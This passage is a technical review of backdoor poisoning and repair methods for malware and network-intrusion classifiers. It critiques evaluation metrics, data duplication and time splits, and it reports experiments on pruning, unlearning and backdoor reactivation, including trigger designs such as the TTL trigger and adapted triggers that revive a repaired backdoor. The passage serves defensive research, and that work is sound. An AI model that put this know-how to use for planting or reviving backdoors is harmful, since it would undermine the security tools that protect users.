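The training data have 0.089 malicious apps for every harmless one, so about 8.2% of the apps are malware. The share is nearer 10% in the full AndroZoo sample, but the published scores imply about 8% in the test set as well. Before the repair, the network detected 89.29% of the malware (its recall), and 92.20% of its alarms were correct (its precision). At the training data's malware rate, 8,170 of every 100,000 apps would be malicious. The network would detect 7,295 of these, miss 875, and raise about 620 false alarms among the 91,830 harmless apps, a false positive rate of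 about 0.7%.

After the repair, clean accuracy was 91.29%, which means 8,710 apps were misclassified. Suppose that recall stayed the same and that all the added errors were harmless apps classified as malware, which fits the paper's explanation of the lost accuracy. Subtracting the 875 missed malicious apps would then leave 7,835 false alarms, a false positive rate of about 8.5%. With 7,295 correct alarms, slightly more than half of all alarms would be false. The assumption about recall hardly affects this share. Even if the repaired network detected every malicious app, about 52% of its alarms would be false.

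A model that labeled every app harmless would be about 92% accurate, slightly better than this network. Yet the defense effectiveness rating for this network is 0.86. The next table shows the same calculation for the repairs that used the larger fine-tuning set.

| Android network, 0.5% poisoning | Clean accuracy | Attack success | False positive rate (calculated) | False share of alarms (calculated) | Rating (calculated) |
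|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 98.5% | 82.9% | 0.7% | 8% | 0.50 |
| PBP, 1% fine-tuning set | 91.3% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 52% | 0.86 |
| PBP, 10% fine-tuning set | 96.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 24% | 0.89 |
| PBP, 10% set, then further training | 98.2% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 11% | 0.88 |

Further training cut the false positive rate by more than half but raised attack success by about two points. Many users would consider that a good trade, but the rating fell slightly. Malware is likely to be rarer in ordinary use than in these data. If 1% of apps were malicious, about nine in ten alarms from the network in the second row would be false.

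### What the effectiveness rating rewards

The rating has a more basic flaw on EMBER, because it ignores the clean-model baseline. Suppose that a repair turned the network with 5% poisoning into an exact copy of a clean one. Attack success would fall from 99.43% to 70.19% with no loss of accuracy, and the rating would be

$$\frac{0.2924 - 0 + 1}{2} = 0.65.$$

Now suppose that a repair made the network call every file malicious. No triggered malware would evade it, and accuracy would fall to 50%, because half the test files are harmless. The rating would be

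$$\frac{0.9943 - 0.4899 + 1}{2} = 0.75.$$

A useless classifier therefore scores higher than a perfectly restored one. PBP scores 0.90 in this setting, but it's impossible to tell from the score whether the excess over 0.65 comes from a more robust network or just one that labels more files as malware.

The rating also depends on the mix of files in the test set. Raising the false positive rate by ten points lowers accuracy by about nine points on the Android data but only five on EMBER, so the same increase lowers the rating less on EMBER. Some of the printed ratings are also wrong. For an EMBER fine-tuning set with 0.6 malicious files per harmless one, Nguyen and colleagues print a rating of 0.852, but the attack success and accuracy in the same row give 0.836.

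### How other defences are tested

Weak evaluation is common in research on backdoor defences. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. They found that only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and plans around it. Only about 48% of the papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences reported clean accuracy, while far more reported attack success. About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run. Most papers didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, and most tests used attacks that change labels, which the usual attacks on malware classifiers don't do.

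They also ran their own tests of about 15 defences on image classifiers, with five attacks and four network designs. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Some runs used networks without a backdoor, and these show how much accuracy a buyer can lose by repairing a clean model. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, average accuracy was 82.4% with BadExpert, a defence that did little to stop attacks. It was 68.3% with Neural Attention Distillation and 39.6% with I-BAU.

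A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the network. Abad and colleagues measured how much each defence's attack success rate varied across three image datasets, and three defences looked very consistent. But on ImageNet-1K, the hardest dataset, two of these defences, including I-BAU, cut accuracy to almost zero, and the third failed altogether. Against a clean-label attack called Narcissus, the defences with the lowest attack success rates on CIFAR-100 also left accuracy below 10%.

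Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on the same attack, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal a failed repair.

The review tested defences only on images, and it used each defence's default settings, which probably underrates some methods. It didn't test PBP. By the review's standards, the PBP experiments are better than many, because Nguyen and colleagues released their code, reported clean accuracy throughout, used clean-label malware attacks and tried four poisoning rates. However, they didn't test an adaptive attacker or report the effect of PBP on a clean network.

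### Faults in the malware data

Duplicate samples in malware datasets can also distort scores. Alam, Bhusal and Rastogi (2024), in *R+R*, examined two collections of Android apps and found that about half of the training samples in each were duplicates, meaning apps with identical feature vectors. Removing duplicates lowered the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are high, by up to 17 points. It also changed which model scored best. In one comparison, a neural network led a set of decision trees by 11 points but trailed it by about 2 once duplicates were removed.

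Duplicates can make attack success rates jump. Suppose that the triggered test apps have $n$ distinct feature vectors, and that vector $j$ occurs $c_j$ times. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the network calls that vector harmless and 0 if it doesn't. The attack success rate is then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j\,a_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j}$$

In one month of the data that Alam and colleagues studied, 348 of the 385 malicious apps had the same vector. Adding the same trigger to identical apps leaves them identical, so a classifier would give all 348 the same verdict, and the attack success rate across the 385 apps would be either below 10% or above 90%. Ordinary detection showed the same effect. Five networks that differed only in their random starting weights had F1 scores of 94.0, 93.7, 24.8, 24.6 and 21.4 in that month.

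Some baselines in the PBP experiments swung between 0% and almost 100% on Android. All the triggered apps came from the Kuguo family, and any with identical feature vectors would get the same classification, which may help explain the swings. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many distinct vectors these apps have, so we can't tell how much independent evidence is behind each percentage.

Duplicates aren't the only source of instability. Alam and colleagues trained an earlier detector from five random starts, using its published code and settings, and its average F1 score ranged from 68.65% to 79.26%. In the PBP experiments, Android networks with a nominal poisoning rate of 2% had attack success rates between 80.4% and 99.5% before any repair. A difference of a few points between two repairs therefore means little unless it holds across several runs.

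The order of the data also matters, because malware changes over time and a real classifier has to judge files newer than its training data. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) tested six Android detectors on 18 time-ordered splits, each with two years of training data followed by two years of test data. On AndroZoo apps, average recall fell from 80.3% in the first test year to 67.4% in the second. Average F1 scores ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period. Nguyen and colleagues used 67% of their Android data for training and 33% for testing, and they don't describe the split as time-ordered. If it was random, the test apps came from the same period as the training apps, and both the original network and the repaired one probably scored better than they would in use.

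Attack success also becomes harder to measure over time. In the second test year, the detectors missed about a third of the malware even without a trigger. If an experimenter added a trigger to those apps, every one that still evaded detection would count as a successful attack. Severi and colleagues avoided this by counting only malware that the model had detected before the attack. The problem is small for Kuguo, since a clean network detects nearly all Kuguo apps that carry the trigger. But the same network misses about 11% of malware overall, so Kuguo is unusually easy to recognise, and a repair may work less well on a harder family.

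The ratio of harmless to malicious samples in a test set affects how serious a loss of accuracy looks. When Tegegn and Rubin changed their test sets from equal numbers to nine harmless apps for every malicious one, F1 scores fell by 19.7% on average, because false alarms rose relative to correct ones. EMBER's test set also has equal numbers of each. If its ratio were nine to one, the false positive rates calculated above would make about 8% of alarms false before PBP and 34% after it.

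An accurate detector may have learned very little about malicious behaviour. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive classifier that used only the names of the code packages in each app. Its F1 score was about 5% below that of Drebin, the best of the six detectors, and it beat all six in one period. A repaired network could likewise regain its accuracy by relearning superficial patterns from the fine-tuning set.

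This risk is greater when the harmless and malicious files come from different places. When Tegegn and Rubin paired malware from VirusShare with harmless apps from AndroZoo, the malware files averaged 7.3 megabytes and the harmless ones 17.5. Sorting by size alone gave an average precision of 72.3%, compared with 51.6% when both classes came from AndroZoo and about 50% for guessing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest both archives as sources of trusted files, but a defender who takes malware from one and harmless apps from the other may fine-tune the network to recognise the archive instead of the malware. Drebin's features don't include file size, but other traces of an app's origin could have the same effect.

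### What a sound test would report

A test of purification on malware classifiers would be much easier to interpret if it reported:

- attack success for a clean and a backdoored network, each before and after the repair, at the same false positive rates (for example, the 0.1% and 1% that Anderson and Roth used for EMBER);
- recall and the false positive rate separately, with the share of false alarms at a stated proportion of malware;
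- the same scores for two cheap alternatives, namely the backdoored network with a lower threshold and a new network trained only on the fine-tuning set;
- attack success over distinct feature vectors, using malware that all the compared networks detect without the trigger;
- results for several families, including small ones and ones that are hard to detect;
- results with the oldest files used for training, newer ones for the repair and the newest for testing;
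- results against an attacker who knows the repair method;
- the running time, and the spread and worst result over repeated runs, each with newly poisoned data, a newly trained network and a new fine-tuning set.

The worst result matters because a buyer repairs one network once and can't measure its attack success rate. If a repair fails one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that five independent runs will all succeed and miss the problem ($0.9^5$). It takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues estimate 20 minutes of computing for their EMBER experiment, and at that rate 29 runs would take less than ten hours.

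## Experiments on intrusion detectors and decision trees

Nguyen and colleagues tested PBP on neural networks that classify files. Many other security classifiers examine network traffic, and many, including the original EMBER model, consist of decision trees.

An intrusion detection system monitors a network and raises an alarm when traffic looks like an attack. Its classifier usually takes flows as input. A flow summarises all the packets in one connection by features such as duration, packet count and average packet length. These features form a table of numbers with no spatial arrangement, much like those of a malware classifier.

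### Pruning and fine-tuning on network traffic

In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of whether backdoor repairs developed for image classifiers work on network traffic. They assumed that the buyer gets a trained detector from a security company that may have planted a backdoor. They used two public collections of simulated traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with over two million flows. For each collection, they trained a neural network with five dense layers of 512 units, and a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote on the classification.

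The trigger used the time to live (TTL), a number in each packet's header that stops lost packets from circulating forever. The packets of a normal flow nearly always share one TTL value. The attacker changed the value in the first packet by one, so the flow's TTL had a standard deviation slightly above zero. Only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 already had this property. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time on all four models.

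For the repair, the defender had trusted flows equal to a quarter of the training set, a larger share than the 10% that Nguyen and colleagues used. Bachl and colleagues pruned the least active units first, as in Fine-Pruning, in all layers, in the first layer only and in the last layer only. The backdoor remained every time, and heavy pruning reduced ordinary accuracy. It did not help to rank units by how often they were active instead of how strongly, or to reverse the backdoor so that it disguised normal traffic as an attack, which was done in case the shortage of attack samples was to blame.

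They then measured how closely each unit's activation correlated with the presence of the trigger. Many units had intermediate correlations, which suggests that most of them served both the backdoor and ordinary classification. If a few idle units had carried the backdoor, the first units removed would have had high correlations and the rest low ones.

Fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate only slightly, and even that took more passes through the data than the original training, so training a new network would have taken less computation. Bachl and colleagues tried many combinations of pruning and fine-tuning, but only pruning part of the first layer had a noticeable effect, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They suspect that this worked because the trigger was so simple, and they don't consider it reliable.

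Fine-tuning also failed on EMBER, but probably for a different reason. Trusted files can reinforce EMBER's blended trigger. Hardly any normal flow has a varying TTL, so trusted flows can't reinforce the TTL trigger, but they also contain almost no examples that would train the network to ignore it.

A more drastic form of fine-tuning had some success. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested Selective Amnesia on a neural network that detects botnet traffic. In this method, the defender trains the network on wrong labels until it forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor, then retrains it on correct labels. A trusted set of 1% of the training data was too small to stop the attack. With 5%, attack success fell from about 65% to 30%, and with 10% it fell further, though the attack still sometimes worked.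 Even 5% may be expensive, because experts have to check security data by hand.

### Tracing a trigger through the network

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, looked for the connections that a trigger uses. Their method applies to networks whose units output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged. For any one flow, some units are inactive and the rest only multiply and add. The network's score for flow $i$, before its conversion to a probability, is therefore a linear function of the features, apart from a constant:

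$$h(x_i) = \beta_i^{\top} x_i, \qquad \phi_{ij} = \beta_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the contribution of feature $j$ to the score. The coefficients $\beta_i$ differ between flows because different units are active.

Suppose that a feature reaches the output through two units. Its weight into the first unit is 2, and that unit's weight into the output is −3. For the second unit, the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. If only the second unit is active on ordinary flows, the feature's coefficient is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the trigger activates both, the coefficient becomes −6 + 0.1 = −5.9, a strong push towards "normal". Setting the weight of 2 to zero removes this push and leaves the ordinary path intact. (These numbers are invented.)

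To find such a feature, the defender calculates each feature's contribution for all flows that the network classifies as normal, and groups flows with similar contributions into clusters. The largest cluster serves as the reference. The defender then looks for features whose average contribution in another cluster differs greatly from that in the reference, and inspects their values.

Høyheim and colleagues tested this on about 1.9 million flows from simulated attacks on a small company, using a network with three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. They put the trigger in 1% of the flows and relabeled the malicious ones as normal. In the first experiment, the trigger set a flow's highest TTL to 66, while ordinary values were 62 to 64. One cluster had 3,233 flows, all with the value 66, and the other had only three such flows among more than 38,000. In the second experiment, the trigger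 also set the lowest TTL to 61. The clusters were less distinct, and 430 triggered flows landed in the larger one, but the two TTL features still stood out.

To repair the network, the defender lists the active paths (chains of connections through active units) that each cluster uses more than 50 times. The defender then zeroes the weights that connect the trigger features to the first hidden layer on the suspicious cluster's paths, and does not retrain the network. The table gives the share of flows that the network classified correctly.

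| Trigger | Test flows | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TTL | Malicious, no trigger | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Highest TTL | Malicious, with trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| Highest TTL | Normal, no trigger | 99.48% | 99.50% |
| Highest TTL | Normal, with trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% |
| Highest and lowest TTL | Malicious, no trigger | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Highest and lowest TTL | Malicious, with trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |
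| Highest and lowest TTL | Normal, no trigger | 99.57% | 99.71% |
| Highest and lowest TTL | Normal, with trigger | 99.99% | 99.96% |

After the repair, about 9% of triggered attacks still succeeded, but the network missed about the same share of malicious flows without the trigger, so the repair removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect. All the printed percentages fit a test sample of 10,000 flows with only 231 malicious ones. If that was the sample, the evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, and the repair raised the number of triggered attacks detected in the first experiment from 12 to 210.

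The method needs data that contain the trigger, although the defender doesn't have to know which samples carry it. A company that still has its poisoned training set has such data, but the buyer of a trained malware classifier usually doesn't. The buyer could analyse files classified as harmless during daily use, but would find the trigger only after the attacker had started using it, and only if enough triggered files had arrived. Høyheim and colleagues also warn that clustering can't distinguish a backdoor from overfitting or a natural correlation. They tested the method on one dataset and didn't compare it with other repairs. Adding a second trigger feature made each one stand out less, so a malware trigger with dozens of features could be much harder to detect.

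### Removing leaves from a random forest

Bachl and colleagues had more success with their random forests. A decision tree sends each flow through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, which holds a verdict. Leaves that no trusted flow reaches don't affect accuracy on trusted data, and the backdoor may depend on them. The defender counts how many trusted flows reach each leaf and removes the least used leaves first.

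The small tree below is an invented example, with 1,000 trusted flows.

| Leaf | Tests on the way to it | Depth | Verdict | Trusted flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | TTL varies | 1 | Normal | 0 |
| B | TTL constant, very many packets | 2 | Attack | 60 |
| C | TTL constant, fewer packets, unusual flags | 3 | Attack | 0 |
| D | TTL constant, fewer packets, usual flags, very long duration | 4 | Normal | 0 |
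| E | TTL constant, fewer packets, usual flags, shorter duration | 4 | Normal | 940 |

Leaf A holds the backdoor. If the defender looks only at usage, A, C and D are tied, and the defender might remove C, which detects a rare attack. A second version of the method considers only leaves with the verdict "normal", because an attacker wants attacks to look normal. That leaves A and D. A third version breaks ties by removing the shallowest leaf first, assuming that a backdoor needs fewer tests than ordinary classification. This removes A, which leaves the TTL test with only one branch, so the test disappears too. A triggered flow with very many packets then goes to leaf B and raises an alarm.

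On UNSW-NB15, the third version brought the attack success rate close to zero. Accuracy was still well above 99% after 90% of the leaves were removed, and the method worked even when the defender had only 1% of the trusted flows. On CIC-IDS-2017, about 30% of the attack survived. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to normal flows in that dataset whose TTL varies. Some trusted flows then reach the same leaves as triggered ones, so those leaves no longer look unused.

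On UNSW-NB15, pruning may have done more than remove the backdoor. Before pruning, the forest missed 15% of attacks without the trigger, so a success rate near zero means that the pruned forest detected triggered attacks better than the original detected ordinary ones. Removing only "normal" leaves probably pushed verdicts towards "attack". This effect was limited, since the pruned forest misclassified less than 1% of flows. But the original scores imply that only about 3% of flows were attacks, so false alarms on even 1% of flows would be a lot compared with the number of real attacks.

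The difference between the two datasets suggests that how well leaf pruning works on malware would depend heavily on the trigger. A trigger made of rare values should lead to leaves that few trusted files reach, while harmless programs would also reach the leaves of a blended trigger.

Ordinary pruning is much less effective. Huang, Zhao and Huang (2020), in *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, planted backdoors in random forests in two ways, by adding triggered samples to the training data and by inserting extra tests directly into the trees. They then applied reduced error pruning, a standard way to simplify trees by cutting branches that don't improve accuracy on clean data. Across six datasets, the attack still succeeded between 88.6% and 100% of the time. On the one malware dataset, from Microsoft, it succeeded every time with both kinds of backdoor.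 (The clean forest was only about 71% accurate there, so this dataset is a weak substitute for EMBER.)

The invented tree shows how a backdoor can survive pruning. Reduced error pruning normally replaces a whole branch with a single leaf. Replacing everything below the TTL test would also delete leaf B, which detects 60 attacks, so the pruning keeps both the test and leaf A. Huang and colleagues likewise note that they prefer to make direct edits higher in the tree, where pruning is unlikely to remove them.

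### Boosted trees

A random forest is easier to repair than the boosted trees that many malware classifiers use. In boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Each leaf holds a number instead of a verdict, and a file's score is the sum of the numbers it gets from all the trees. Suppose a leaf in one tree adds 2 to the score of certain malware, and a leaf in a later tree corrects this by −0.5. Deleting the first leaf changes the total from 1.5 to −0.5, which could change the verdict from malicious to harmless.

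A defender could still set a leaf's number to zero if no trusted file reaches it, because this doesn't change any trusted file's score. But the trees in the forests of Bachl and colleagues usually had many thousands of leaves each, while EMBER's original model has 100 small trees. A large trusted set would probably reach nearly all the leaves in EMBER's model, so the defender could set few of them to zero.

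The neural-network methods don't apply to decision trees, which have no units to prune, no batch statistics to match and no gradient for adjusting their tests. Boosting does use the gradient of the loss with respect to each sample's score, but only to determine what the next tree should correct. Severi and colleagues left trees out of their 2024 test of Selective Amnesia because fine-tuning "is not well defined" for them.

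One experiment did remove a backdoor from finished boosted trees. Lin, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree*, developed a way to make a model forget chosen training samples without retraining all of it. To choose a test, boosting compares the possible splits of the samples into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$ by their gain:

$$\mathrm{Gain} = \frac{\big(\sum_{L} g_i\big)^2}{\sum_{L} h_i} + \frac{\big(\sum_{R} g_i\big)^2}{\sum_{R} h_i} - \frac{\big(\sum_{L\cup R} g_i\big)^2}{\sum_{L\cup R} h_i}$$

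For sample $i$, $g_i$ is the predicted probability minus the true label, and $h_i$ is the predicted probability times one minus that probability. A split has a high gain if it groups samples with similar errors on one side. If the earlier trees give 100 poisoned harmless files a 90% probability of being malicious, a split on the trigger that isolates them adds $90^2/9 = 900$ to the gain. The split loses this advantage once the model unlearns those files.

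The algorithm recalculates the gains in each tree without the unwanted samples. If a test still ranks near the top, the algorithm keeps it. Otherwise, it retrains the branch below that test. It then updates the numbers in the leaves and moves on to the next tree, whose task has changed along with the output of the earlier trees.

Lin and colleagues tested this on four datasets unrelated to security, using an attack that changed labels. The last column of the table uses the formula for the remaining share of the poisoning's effect, where 0 means the model is as vulnerable as a clean one.

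| Dataset | Attack success, clean model | Backdoored model | After forgetting | Share remaining (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 9.7% | 0.01 |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 5.6% | 0.02 |
| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 3.5% | 0.02 |
| Covtype | 47.8% | 100% | 51.7% | 0.07 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Covtype's baseline is probably high because the test also counts samples that really belong to the attacker's class.

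The algorithm removed the backdoors almost completely, but the defender had to specify exactly which samples were poisoned. The algorithm also needs the training data and statistics saved during training. Someone who buys a malware classifier has none of this. Memory is another obstacle, since the method used 128 gigabytes for only 5,000 training samples on a text dataset with 1.36 million features, about as many as a large Drebin set.

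*SecureCut* (2023) covers unlearning in boosted trees whose training data are spread over several organisations. It covers removing whole features as well as samples, which would suit removing a backdoor that depends on one dispensable feature, such as the TTL.

A defender could also adapt adversarial unlearning from neural networks by searching for harmful changes without gradients and retraining on the results. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes a version of this as a defense against ordinary adversarial examples. Random search guided by the model's scores produced altered samples, and retraining with them raised a robustness score for boosted trees from 0.372 to 0.755 on phishing data, but by only 0.075 on UNSW-NB15. The experiment involved no backdoor, and the retraining used the original training set.

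Developers who still have their training data can filter it and retrain. A 2024 method by Severi and colleagues groups the training samples by their most important features, isolates suspicious clusters and retrains. It works with any type of classifier, and they report reductions in attack success of up to 90%. Security models are often small enough to retrain quickly. In timing tests by Lin and colleagues, LightGBM, a common boosting program, trained on 5.5 million samples with 28 features in about three and a half minutes. A buyer with a large trusted dataset might therefore do better to train new trees than to look for a way to repair the old ones.

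### What readable features make possible

Many features of security classifiers have a meaning that an analyst can check. For example, an analyst knows that small variations in the TTL shouldn't decide whether traffic is an attack. In a photograph, by contrast, no single pixel is suspicious in itself.

Bachl and colleagues used this knowledge with partial dependence plots, which work for any type of classifier. The defender sets feature $j$ to the same value $w$ in all $n$ trusted samples and averages the model's outputs:

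$$\mathrm{PD}_j(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x_i \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } w\big)$$

Plotting this for many values of $w$ shows how the model's output depends on the feature. For the backdoored network on CIC-IDS-2017, the average output dropped sharply at a small standard deviation of the TTL instead of staying flat as expected.

The average TTL also strongly affected the output, because attack and normal traffic in both collections happened to have different TTL values and the models had learned this difference. Poisoning wasn't the cause. An attacker could exploit such a pattern just as well as a planted one, so finding it is useful, but the defender can't tell from the plot whether anyone planted it.

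These plots can miss a trigger with several features. If the backdoor needs two unusual values at once, setting one of them activates it only in trusted samples that already have the other. If 1% of trusted samples have that other value, the curve can fall by at most 0.01. The plots can also miss a backdoor that targets one family, because few trusted samples belong to that family.

For decision trees, the defender can also recover the trigger as an explicit rule. Huang and colleagues first collect inputs that take unusual paths through the trees. A logic solver then searches for a small set of feature values that sends other inputs down the same paths. On medical data, it correctly returned a rule with three values: average texture 15, area error 50 and worst symmetry 0.3. On images of handwritten digits, it returned brightness values for pixels 722, 723 and 751. Both rules activate the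 backdoor, but an expert can assess only the medical one, because its features are named measurements.

The search is slow, and its difficulty can grow very quickly with problem size. On the Microsoft malware data, planting a backdoor directly in the trees took about eight minutes, while recovering it took 3.7 hours. The trigger had only two features, the search allowed changes to at most three, and the solver started from a sample in which half the inputs carried the trigger. Huang and colleagues argue that the same approach would work on boosted trees, but they tested only random forests.

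A defender who has identified a suspicious feature may not need to repair the model. In both experiments by Høyheim and colleagues, capping the highest TTL at 64 before classification would have disabled the trigger if the backdoor needed the exact value 66. A developer can also retrain the model without the feature, and Bachl and colleagues advise against giving a model every available feature to begin with.

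These options are more limited for malware. Drebin's features have names, so an analyst can ask why a permission makes an app look harmless. More than half of the positions in EMBER's feature vector are hash bins, which are hard for an analyst to judge. Triggers in EMBER files are more likely to use the few editable features, which are readable, but the values in a blended trigger would look normal to an analyst too.

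## Whether removal lasts and whether it can be proved

A low attack success rate right after a repair can mean that the network has lost what it learned about the trigger, or that it has kept most of this learning and only the link to its final answer is broken. In the second case, further training might bring the backdoor back. Two studies from 2024 tried to tell these possibilities apart on image classifiers.

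### Repaired networks under further training

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, briefly trained repaired networks further on data that included a few poisoned images. They reasoned that a network with no trace of the backdoor would learn little from so few examples, so if the backdoor returned quickly, some of it must have survived the repair. For comparison, they ran the same test on a network that had never been poisoned and on one repaired by "exact purification", in which the defender knows the real trigger, adds it to trusted images and trains the network to label them correctly.

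The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a 5% poisoning rate, averaged over four attacks. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains against it, and PAM is the remedy Min and colleagues propose.

| Network | After repair | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
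| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 4.6% |

The network repaired with FST looked as safe as the one that had never been poisoned, but its backdoor came back almost completely. The test included one clean-label attack, the kind closest to malware poisoning, and its success rate returned to at least 90% after each of the five existing methods. Results varied more on a larger network, ResNet-50, where the same attack's success rate recovered to only 24% after I-BAU and 18% after FT-SAM.

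In another experiment, the attacker could only adapt the triggered images to the repaired network, not alter the network itself. Attack success rose by an average of 66 percentage points across the five methods but stayed low on clean networks. It averaged about 32% when the attacker had prepared for a different repair method from the one the defender used.

Min and colleagues attribute the difference to how far a repair moves the weights. They mixed the backdoored network's weights $W_0$ with the repaired network's weights $W_1$, using $(1-t)W_0 + tW_1$. After exact purification, the trigger kept failing until the backdoored network contributed more than 80% of the mixture. With the existing methods, attack success tended to rise above 20% once it contributed more than half.

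Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further along this path. It starts with an approximate trigger from BTI-DBF and then solves

$$\min_W \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\Big(f\big(W + \rho\,\tfrac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert};\, x\big),\, y\Big)$$

where the average runs over trusted images and images with the approximate trigger, all correctly labelled. At each step, the method goes back a distance $\rho$ towards the backdoored weights, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current weights. The backdoor is stronger at that earlier point, so the gradient still pushes against it after attack success at the current weights has fallen to almost nothing.

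PAM lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.6% to 92.7%. After further training, attack success averaged 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet, with a worst case of 14.3%. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this, but Min and colleagues report that performance changes little once $\rho$ is above 0.3, and they suggest choosing $\rho$ by watching clean accuracy.

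### Measuring what remains

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the residue inside the network. They used the trigger-activated change to find the units most involved in the backdoor, then compared those units' outputs on triggered images across three networks: the backdoored one (A), the repaired one (D) and a clean one (C). With $S^{(l)}$ as a measure of similarity in layer $l$ of $N$, their backdoor existence coefficient is

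$$\rho_{\mathrm{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 1 for the original backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. The coefficient stayed high in many repaired networks whose attack success rate was near zero. It was notably high in networks repaired with FST, possibly because resetting the last layer disconnects the backdoor without erasing it. It was lower in those repaired with I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU.

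Zhu and colleagues then measured how often an attacker could reactivate the backdoor by adapting the trigger, averaging the results over seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Repair | Original trigger | Adapted trigger, attacker sees the weights | Adapted trigger, attacker can only query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
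| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

These figures overstate the residue, because adapted triggers also fool networks that never had a backdoor. Across four combinations of network and dataset, an attacker who could see the weights succeeded 79.3% of the time on repaired networks and 61.7% on clean ones. The rates were 93.9% and 85.0% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, and the gap was widest on Tiny ImageNet, at 71.0% and 39.8%. Much of the attack's success therefore did not depend on the old backdoor, although repaired networks were more vulnerable than clean ones. The stronger evidence for a residue is that backdoors were usually easier to reactivate in networks with a higher coefficient.

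Zhu and colleagues offer only a partial remedy. Adding random noise to every input weakened the attack, but with the most noise, FST's network was only 67% accurate and the attack still worked 58% of the time. They suggest designing future repairs to lower the coefficient as well as the attack success rate. A defender can't lower the coefficient directly, because calculating it requires the trigger and a clean network.

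The coefficient could also be unstable on EMBER. Its denominator is $1 - S_{C,A}$, because a network's similarity to itself is 1. The blended trigger moves a clean network's activations towards "harmless" too, which could bring $S_{C,A}$ close to 1 and the denominator close to 0.

A backdoor can return even without new poison, as it did when Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned a pruned network on clean images.

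### Retraining a malware classifier

Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested malware classifiers, but whether a repair lasts matters more for these than for image classifiers, because malware changes and vendors have to keep retraining. A vendor who trains a new network on all the accumulated data discards the repaired weights, and any poisoned files still in the data can plant the backdoor again. Updating the repaired network with new files instead preserves the repair, but also any trace of the backdoor that the repair left behind.

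Nguyen and colleagues tested the second case only under favourable conditions. The backdoor stayed weak when they trained the repaired Android networks further on the same trusted apps, but they didn't continue training on newer malware or add poisoned files. It is therefore still unknown how well PBP's repair survives a vendor's normal update cycle.

Min and colleagues' test would be harder to interpret on malware. It relies on clean networks learning almost nothing from a few poisoned samples. But Tian and colleagues sometimes planted a backdoor in an EMBER classifier with a single poisoned file, so a clean network might acquire the backdoor during the test. With the blended EMBER trigger, a clean network also classifies most of the triggered malware as benign before the test begins. A useful test would measure how much faster the backdoor returns in a repaired network than it forms in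 a clean one.

Retraining could also help the defender. Once an attacker uses the trigger on real malware and antivirus engines catch some of it, those files enter the feeds with the label "malicious". Training on them amounts to exact purification, which was the only repair in the study that used the real trigger, and the effect of that repair lasted. But this protection would come only after the attacker had used the backdoor.

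### Poison in the fine-tuning set

A defender who collects trusted files from public archives may pick up some of the attacker's files, and checking the labels would not reveal them. If the archive has the same poisoning rate as the training data, a fine-tuning set of 60,000 EMBER files would contain about 300 poisoned files at a rate of 0.5%, or three on average for the 30-file attack of Tian and colleagues.

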